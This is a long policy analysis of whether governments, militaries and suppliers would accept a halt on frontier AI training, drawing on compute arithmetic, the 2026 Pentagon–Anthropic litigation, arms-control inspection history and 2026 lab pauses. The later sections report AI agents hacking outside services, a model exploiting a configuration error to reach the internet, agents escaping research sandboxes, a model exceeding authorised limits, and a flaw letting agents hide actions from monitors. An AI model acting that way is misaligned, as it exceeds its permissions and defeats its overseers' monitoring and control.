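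The calculation does not show that such a country could reach today's frontier. Grok 3, released in early 2025, used more than seven times as much computing as the example. Its developer's newest data centre holds about 550,000 chips, most of them faster than an H100. A laboratory also needs good training data, computing for failed experiments, and researchers with experience of running very large jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski think money alone cannot buy that experience.

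An outsider could catch up over time, though. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a sevenfold gap in computing would close in about two years. The leaders would ordinarily have advanced further by then, but under a halt they would stay where they were.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

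The fear of losing access to American models became much more concrete in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, available only to approved users, was the same model with some of those safeguards removed.

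On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to the models without warning, as did American users.

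The US government used its existing export-control powers in a new way. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that it had previously applied such controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model itself. American officials also hadn't generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export.

The reason for the order is still disputed. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but it said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the letter is not public and mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

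On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos. Fable 5 became available internationally again on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Foreign politicians took the episode as a warning. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". Kerry, who was at the Commerce Department when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, compares the reaction with the one that followed those leaks. European distrust lasted for years after Washington changed its rules.

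However, the order restricted only the use of models, whereas a halt would restrict only training. A government that wants its hospitals and ministries to keep working through the next cut-off can store copies of open-weight models and buy machines to run them. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from July 2026, recommends running it on a group of at least 64 chips. Fear of a cut-off is therefore a good reason to run models domestically, but a much weaker reason to train a frontier model.

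The case for staying out is strongest in cyber defence, where an older model may not be good enough if attackers have a better one. British and American government testers found the open model Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. A halt could ease this problem by stopping the closed models from improving, but it might also stop open developers from catching up, leaving the defender dependent on foreign models for longer.

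### An industry to build

Governments also want AI to create exports and jobs. In October, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Those services rely on inference, so the UAE could keep selling them under a halt on training.

Abu Dhabi has other ties to continued training. In November OpenAI signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. If they invest, a halt could reduce the value of their shares, as it could Microsoft's, even if the data centres they host kept earning rent.

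European bidders may have less to lose from a halt than the Commission's plans suggest. The tender requires an equal split of computing between training and inference, but industry experts told the news site Reporter that demand is closer to 30 per cent training and 70 per cent inference. They also said that very few companies want to rent computing to train their own models. The Commission has not chosen the winners, so it could still change this requirement before anyone builds. The EU would give up its hope of a European frontier laboratory, but most of the planned capacity could still be used.

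South Korea would find joining a halt harder, because its government is paying companies to train the frontier models that a halt would forbid. It would also have to consider SK Hynix and Samsung, whose memory sales depend partly on new AI data centres. But Korean companies that adapt existing models for factories, phones and cars could continue, and some of them might prefer that to an expensive race against much larger laboratories.

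### The latecomers' complaint

Governments without a frontier laboratory can also object that a halt would preserve the lead of those that have one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, according to which the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing for frontier AI. All 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. Under a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, American companies could keep selling models trained with far more computing, while no newcomer could legally train even an equivalent of GPT-4 by the same methods.

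The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, contains a similar inequality. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which all exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its nuclear material. In exchange, members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and should get help with it. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

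Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the five nuclear powers it recognises still have their weapons more than half a century later. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India called the treaty discriminatory and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, but in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to let it buy civilian technology. A government that wants to stay outside a halt on frontier model training could take some encouragement from India's case.

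A halt would be better for latecomers than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because it would stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from training better models. The treaty did not stop the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from building more and better bombs. Without a halt, most countries would probably fall further behind, since the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. Countries that cannot afford to keep up would therefore lose little from a halt.

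The size of the remaining lead would depend largely on the ceiling on training compute. Latecomers could catch up legally while the leaders waited if negotiators set it at the level of the largest existing model, but the gap would stay if they set it at 10^24 FLOP. Latecomers would be right to ask before signing whether a high ceiling would last, since it might have to come down as algorithms improved, perhaps just as they approached it.

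In other respects the bargain is worse than the nuclear treaty's. Companies above the AI ceiling would earn money from their models every day, whereas a nuclear weapon earns its owner no income. The nuclear treaty also lets a country run reactors on its own soil, while access to a foreign AI model would last only as long as the supplier's government allowed it. After the Fable 5 order, a cautious government would want more than a promise of access, probably copies of the models or some other form of benefit-sharing.

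Security also helped the nuclear treaty succeed. Japan and West Germany could forgo nuclear weapons partly because the United States protected them, and many countries wanted their neighbours to forgo them too. A halt offers comparable security only to governments that believe an uncontrollable AI would endanger them wherever it was built. Governments that doubt the danger will see mainly the harm to their industry.

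The nuclear treaty has lasted with four nuclear-armed states outside it, but a halt might fail if even one capable state stayed out. If the fear behind a halt is correct, a single country that trained a dangerous model could harm everyone, even if every other country complied. Barnett thinks that diplomatic pressure, economic pressure or the threat of force might contain a few states that refuse to cooperate, but that enough unmonitored chips in those states could make a halt impossible to enforce. A country with 5,000 chips could probably stay out for some years without much effect on the frontier, but a country with several hundred thousand could not.

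### Could chip supplies hold them to terms?

Supporters of a halt can reply that few of these countries could stay out for long, because nearly all depend on American chips. According to the same index, about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The EU has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to supply its gigafactories. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that Europe's plan to catch up would still run on American chips.

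The Gulf states have already accepted American conditions in return for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and HUMAIN, with conditions on security and reporting. The UAE also agreed to limit its cooperation with China. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the Stargate UAE site, so its operators will also be subject to American law. The United States could probably add a ban on large training runs to the conditions for future deliveries.

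That would work best for planned capacity, since Washington would have much less control over chips that had already arrived. One approved batch of 35,000 GB300s has the raw computing power of more than 80,000 H100s, four times the number in the earlier example. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand.

The threat would also fail if a halt stopped the production of AI chips, because the United States would then have nothing to offer in return for good behaviour and nothing to withhold. A narrower halt that let countries buy chips for inference would give them a continuing reason to cooperate.

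Pressure can also make countries seek other suppliers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries that fear being cut off by the United States will turn to Chinese AI. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips for itself, so it could not quickly replace Nvidia abroad, but its open models are available now.

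Satellite navigation is a precedent, even among allies. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They think states could likewise build their own AI, because no assurance from a single supplier is fully credible.

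But Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016, and an independent chip industry is harder to build than a satellite system. American pressure could probably keep most of these countries from training frontier models for several years, if the United States also kept to the halt. Pressure would be much less reliable for a halt meant to last decades, because each new American threat would give these countries another reason to fund their own chips.

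## How does military demand work against a halt?

Military demand could obstruct a halt even though armed forces buy much less AI than businesses do. Armed forces can keep their work secret, and governments are usually more willing to limit an industry than to limit their own defence.

### Running, adapting and training

Militaries mostly use frontier AI by running models that already exist. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's main model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* notes that in March 2026 the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing campaign in Iran, although President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it. A halt on training would not affect this use, so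 a defence ministry has much less reason to oppose a halt than to oppose an order to withdraw existing models.

Armed forces also want models adapted to their work. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users. In 2024, researchers at several Chinese institutions, including the Academy of Military Science, reported adapting an open-weight model from Meta to answer questions about military intelligence. They used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

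Adapting an existing model for military use takes little computing. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per token, or fragment of a word, for each of the model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at each step). Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens of military documents therefore takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in a little over two days. This total is less than a thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP ceiling, so a halt with that ceiling would not prevent the adaptation unless it also counted the original model's training.

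Only new frontier training conflicts directly with a halt. Armed forces mostly leave that training to commercial laboratories, but they want the resulting models quickly. In a strategy memorandum of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the department's users to get the newest models within 30 days of public release. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos in April, within weeks of its announcement, while the department was fighting Anthropic in court.

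A halt would end the armed forces' supply of better models, but it would also give officers more time to learn where the existing ones fail. Models now change every few months, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before approving it for operations, because Anthropic cannot patch a model like ordinary software and has to replace it. Whether the extra time would make up for the lost improvements depends mostly on whether the enemy's models stopped improving too.

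### Contracts worth a day of Nvidia's profit

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was for two years, so the full amount, paid evenly, would have been $100 million a year. That was about 2 per cent of its annualised revenue in the summer of 2025, but only 0.12 per cent of the $81 billion it reported in late 2026. OpenAI's full $200 million, if paid in one year, would be 0.4 per cent of its current sales. The four agreements together were worth at most $800 million, and Nvidia made that much profit in little more than a day last quarter.

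The Pentagon's wider AI budget is much larger, but most of it does not go to the laboratories. For fiscal year 2026 the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including about $9.4 billion for aerial drones and $1.2 billion for software to connect different machines. If the laboratories had received all of the software money, it would have covered less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic alone owes its suppliers over the next twelve months.

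OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not depend on military budgets, though a company that mainly makes military drones may. If a halt exempted military contracts, those contracts could pay for only a small part of today's frontier training. A government that wanted to continue the training would need to spend far more, probably tens of billions of dollars a year, and the increase might be hard to hide from its legislature.

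### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet do the prohibited work reliably and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

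The same January memorandum required every new AI contract to permit any lawful use. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also said the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs.

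Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also prohibited every company that did business with the military from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The department sent the formal designation on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's deputies, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

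Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in late March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not followed a fair procedure. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and there was no evidence that Anthropic was one. The company could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Judge Lin also wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

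The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interference with the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

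The two rulings are compatible. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and might also train it to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, for the judges, the question depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

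The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its own contracts and tell its contractors to remove it from that work. Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, so other agencies can use Claude and defence contractors can use it in their civilian business. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings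 in favour of the executive since 2018.

### A government's power over a laboratory

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, and the government offered no evidence against this. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the full value of the contract. Most of the harm would have come from losing private customers that also sell to the military and could not risk those sales.

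This broadly supports the view that military influence over AI companies comes less from spending than from law, secrecy and politics. But spending matters indirectly, because a ban on contractors is powerful only if they need the Pentagon's money. The law also limited the government. Judge Lin blocked the widest measure within a month, and Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act.

The dispute is less informative about a training halt, because it concerned the use of an existing model and nobody ordered Anthropic to train a stronger one. The appeals court ruled on restrictions built into a product, so its reasoning does not obviously apply to a company that declines to build the next product. The Defense Production Act might one day support an order to train a model for the military, but that is legally uncertain. If Congress passed a halt, the newer and more specific law would normally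 prevail over the 1950 act, unless Congress exempted defence.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what could happen to a laboratory that stopped training alone. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A laboratory that paused could lose its military customers to competitors that continued, and officials might accuse it of weakening the country. A halt that bound every laboratory would prevent competitors from continuing, but officials might still make that accusation.

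A government that wanted a halt could also use these powers to enforce it, by denying federal contracts to any company that trained above the ceiling. Most large cloud companies would take that seriously. The Trump administration has used its powers for the opposite purpose. After the appeals court's April decision, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the military needed "full access" to Anthropic's models if it built them into sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk.

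### Why the United States and China find it hard to stop

A security dilemma arises when one state arms to protect itself and its rival, unsure that the motive is defensive, arms in response. Both spend more and end up less safe. AI makes the problem worse because the same data centre can train a model for office work or for war, so each government tends to count the other's commercial progress as military progress.

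"Intelligentised" warfare has been an aim of China's military modernisation since at least 2019. In 2025 Chinese military buyers published about a dozen tenders that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model and could drive itself on support missions. Tenders and trade displays are much better evidence of what officers want than of what works in combat. These examples show demand for running and adapting models, which a training halt would permit, and none of them required a new frontier training run.

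However, American officials also worry about future models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the AI diplomacy with China, said in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials could make the same argument about American models, which are stronger. In the same week, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

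This example uses invented numbers to show how much trust a halt would need. Suppose a government values a halt that both sides keep at 4 and a race between them at 2. Racing while the other side stops is worth 3, because the danger of an uncontrollable AI remains, and stopping while the other side races is worth 0. The government should then stop only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to stop too. If it fears that falling behind could lose it a war, and so values stopping alone at −4, that threshold rises to about 86 per cent. If it prefers racing alone to a halt by both sides, trust is not enough, and it will stop only under threat of a penalty.

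Better inspections could make each side more confident that the other will comply, while secret military sites would make it less confident. Two governments that both prefer a mutual halt may still race if they doubt each other's compliance. Trump's public remarks suggest that he might prefer the US to race alone. In November he repeated that whoever wins in AI wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), but he also said that the US and China could set up safeguards together.

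### From the September dialogue to Shenzhen

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the Chinese one uses the term AI and the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

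On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add safeguards that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

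The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but he gave two versions of the agreement. In one, a person would take part in "any military decisions". In the other, the limit applied only to major military operations. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's report is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention a military agreement.

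In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the new understanding covers much more. But it concerns the use of AI in war, so an army could follow it while training ever stronger models. A rival would also struggle to check compliance, since nobody outside a command post can easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

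The dialogue is more useful for a halt as a way for each side to learn how the other tests its models, which may bring the two closer to agreeing on which abilities are dangerous. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for example if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into a foreign ministry. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

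### Exempting the military

Lawmakers often leave defence out of rules on AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The EU would have had trouble regulating national security anyway, because its members are responsible for their own. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also leaves out national defence.

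The military exemption does limited damage to the AI Act, which mostly deals with harm from AI in use. If a company sells a military system to hospitals, the Act applies from then on. A halt would have to cover military models from the start of training, because the people who want one fear what a model might do once it exists, whoever owns it. A laboratory could also train a frontier model under a defence contract and later argue that its civilian version was only an adaptation.

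A military exemption would damage trust abroad even if a government used it honestly. Suppose the United States exempted one classified site with 100,000 H100s and used it only to run existing models. Beijing would know that the site could repeat the Grok 3 training run in about four and a half months. It would probably demand a similar site, and Washington would then worry about that one. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let outsiders track the chips in sensitive military facilities or inspect classified research programmes. Other countries would need proof that no secret programme existed, and even an honest government might find that hard to give.

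The laboratories could not vouch for such sites either. Judge Lin's order shows that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and has no technical means of enforcing its terms there. Military and commercial sites are also becoming harder to tell apart. In October 2025 the US Air Force offered companies more than 3,000 acres on five bases for private AI data centres. If one of those companies later trained a frontier model there, the government could cite base security to keep inspectors out.

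Barnett mentions that, as a last resort, states could switch off chips they do not trust each other to monitor and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Armed forces would hardly accept this for computers they use every day, but it might work for a military site that is still empty or holds spare chips.

Exempting small military sites would weaken a halt less than exempting all military work. A site with 64 H100s could run an open model such as Kimi K3, but it would need about 15 months of continuous training to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 25 years to match the compute used to train GPT-4. A halt could leave military sites of that size alone and still require inspections of larger ones. But many small sites might work together on one training run, and an army with hundreds of thousands of users would probably want larger sites.

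### What Soviet and American inspectors saw

Armed forces have let an enemy inspect very sensitive sites before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each side's inspectors had visited the other's bases and watched missiles being cut up, crushed or blown apart.

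The inspectors also faced a problem similar to telling training from inference. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked similar from the outside. American inspectors therefore lived next to the factory, measured large shipments leaving it and X-rayed missile canisters to check their contents. Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket-motor plant in Utah in a similar way.

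The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range nuclear weapons, so inspectors needed to know how many warheads a missile carried. Neither side wanted to reveal its warhead designs. Crews therefore opened the front of a missile the inspectors had chosen and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. Under a halt, inspectors might similarly check how many chips a military site held and whether those chips were being used for a large training run, without reading what the military asked its models.

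Even then, the two countries limited what they would show each other. During the INF talks, the United States had demanded the right to inspect almost any site. When the Soviet Union became willing to accept this in 1987, American agencies and defence contractors objected to Soviet inspectors at their own sites, and the United States withdrew the demand. The treaty allowed inspections only at agreed sites, and these ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, and left the treaty in 2019.

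Chips would also be harder to check than missiles. A missile needs a launcher, a crew and test flights, and satellites can observe much of this. Satellites can also spot a large data centre, but inspectors would need to know what its chips are doing, and the methods for finding out are still immature. Missing a violation could also matter more. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. One hidden training run might change it if the resulting model let its owner disable a rival's defences before the rival could respond.

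The INF treaty also took about six years to negotiate, with a break of more than a year, and START took nine years to negotiate and three more to enter into force. The cost of frontier training runs is growing 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, and at that rate it would rise at least 190-fold during six years of negotiation. Negotiators would therefore probably need a temporary limit while they worked out the inspections, and each army would have to accept some risk in the meantime.

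China has less experience of such inspections. It belonged to neither treaty, although it has received international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the 1990s. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China, Russia and the United States said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two countries', and Global Times called three-way negotiations at this stage neither fair nor realistic. Beijing could make the same objection to a halt in AI, since it has much less computing power for AI than the United States and would have to stop while it was behind.

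## What happened when AI work was slowed in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted parts of their own training, their chief executives asked the whole industry to slow down, and several American states stopped approving data centres. No government ordered a halt to frontier training. These slowdowns were all short, voluntary or local, and none tested what suppliers would do under a binding halt, but they offer some evidence of how suppliers and governments behave when AI work stops.

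### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The pause applied to inference, but it must also have interrupted some reinforcement learning (RL), the part of training that relies on inference.

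OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI put its own new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

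The White House seems not to have objected. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an official saying only that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the model. OpenAI's posts mention no objection from a supplier either. A supplier would have had little reason to object, since a customer with a take-or-pay contract owes the same amount even if it stops training for two weeks.

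Suppliers may have gained from the new safeguards, because monitoring a training run can require more chips. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its most capable models during RL and testing, and estimates that they need about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference they monitor. If a model's attempts at its training tasks occupy 10,000 chips, the monitors need roughly another 2,000.

The second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape and reach the live internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days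 after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 11 days, which is nearly twice the estimated training compute of GPT-4 but 8 per cent of that of Grok 3. OpenAI probably lost less than this amount, since it could use some of its machines for other work.

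OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not checked the fixes. A company can end a voluntary pause on its own judgement, but in a binding halt between rival countries, a three-week delay in announcing a restart and fixes that nobody outside had checked would hardly satisfy the other side.

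Late in September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The decision applied to the release, not to training, and it did not delay OpenAI's products for long, since customers were using GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

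### Anthropic's pause

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended the riskier RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, for several weeks while it built software to detect and block escape attempts.

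By 31 August most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others needed improved detection software, and Anthropic gave no date for their return. The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that both companies stopped only the parts of their work that they could not yet trust. It also guesses that suspending the RL environments cost Anthropic far more than suspending the tests.

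Anthropic had accepted a different kind of delay in April, when it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it used in production. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. A laboratory under heavy commercial pressure can evidently accept a few weeks' delay when it has a specific fault to fix.

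It is much less certain that Anthropic would stop for longer while its competitors continued. The company had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that promise in February, as Axios notes. In August it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which would spare it from stopping alone.

By December OpenAI had been training its frontier models again for two months, and Anthropic had been running most of its RL for more than three. Neither had cut its computing orders enough for its suppliers to notice, and Anthropic signed large new contracts during the autumn. No supplier had to choose between supporting a customer's pause and protecting its own income, as it would in a long halt.

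### How investors reacted to the September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. On Monday the main index of American chip shares fell 5.9 per cent. Micron lost more than 5 per cent, and Broadcom and AMD each lost more than 4, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, a much broader index of technology shares, fell only 0.56 per cent.

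Share prices fell most at the companies that depend most on expansion. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) reports that ASML fell 6.7 per cent during the day, while the American equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research fell 7 to 8 per cent. TSMC, which can keep its factories busy with other products, fell 1.2 per cent.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that, among the largest cloud companies, shares in Google's parent Alphabet were up almost 2 per cent late that morning and Microsoft's were up 1.6 per cent, while Amazon's were down about 1.6 per cent. The analyst Gil Luria told her that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers would "just all stop building data centers" and earn money from the ones they had. He compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic,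 which increased its cash flow because it kept using the existing ones. Shares in several software companies that investors had expected AI to hurt also rose, by 4 to 7.4 per cent.

These movements are limited evidence that chip makers have more to fear from a slowdown than hyperscalers do. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5 per cent that day for the first time since 2023, and oil prices were high, which would have hurt shares anyway. There was also no actual halt for investors to react to. Luria said the laboratories were "not actually slowing down" until they announced a moratorium on training, which none had done.

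Other analysts doubted that much would change. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a significant new risk for chip makers but did not expect a massive slowdown, because the leading laboratories had just begun large new investments in infrastructure (finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026)). Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown in growth, according to Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

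### Two refusals and a voluntary accord

President Trump rejected the calls at once. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and said that only China was happy about it. He also argued that American law already forbids companies from creating dangerous technologies and punishes them for the damage their products cause. This argument against new rules does not answer Amodei's concern, because a penalty after the damage would be of little use if nobody could control the system that caused it.

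China rejected the idea too, dismissing calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", according to Mint's *US market crash*. Each government therefore refused without finding out whether the other would have joined. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue where they could raise the question, but it did not commit either government to slow down.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

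An external auditor is fairly close to the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed, but the reported terms include nothing like his agreed limit on the rate of progress. Google and Nvidia could therefore sign without giving up any sales. The accord is decent evidence that large suppliers will accept supervision, but it is almost no evidence that they would accept a halt.

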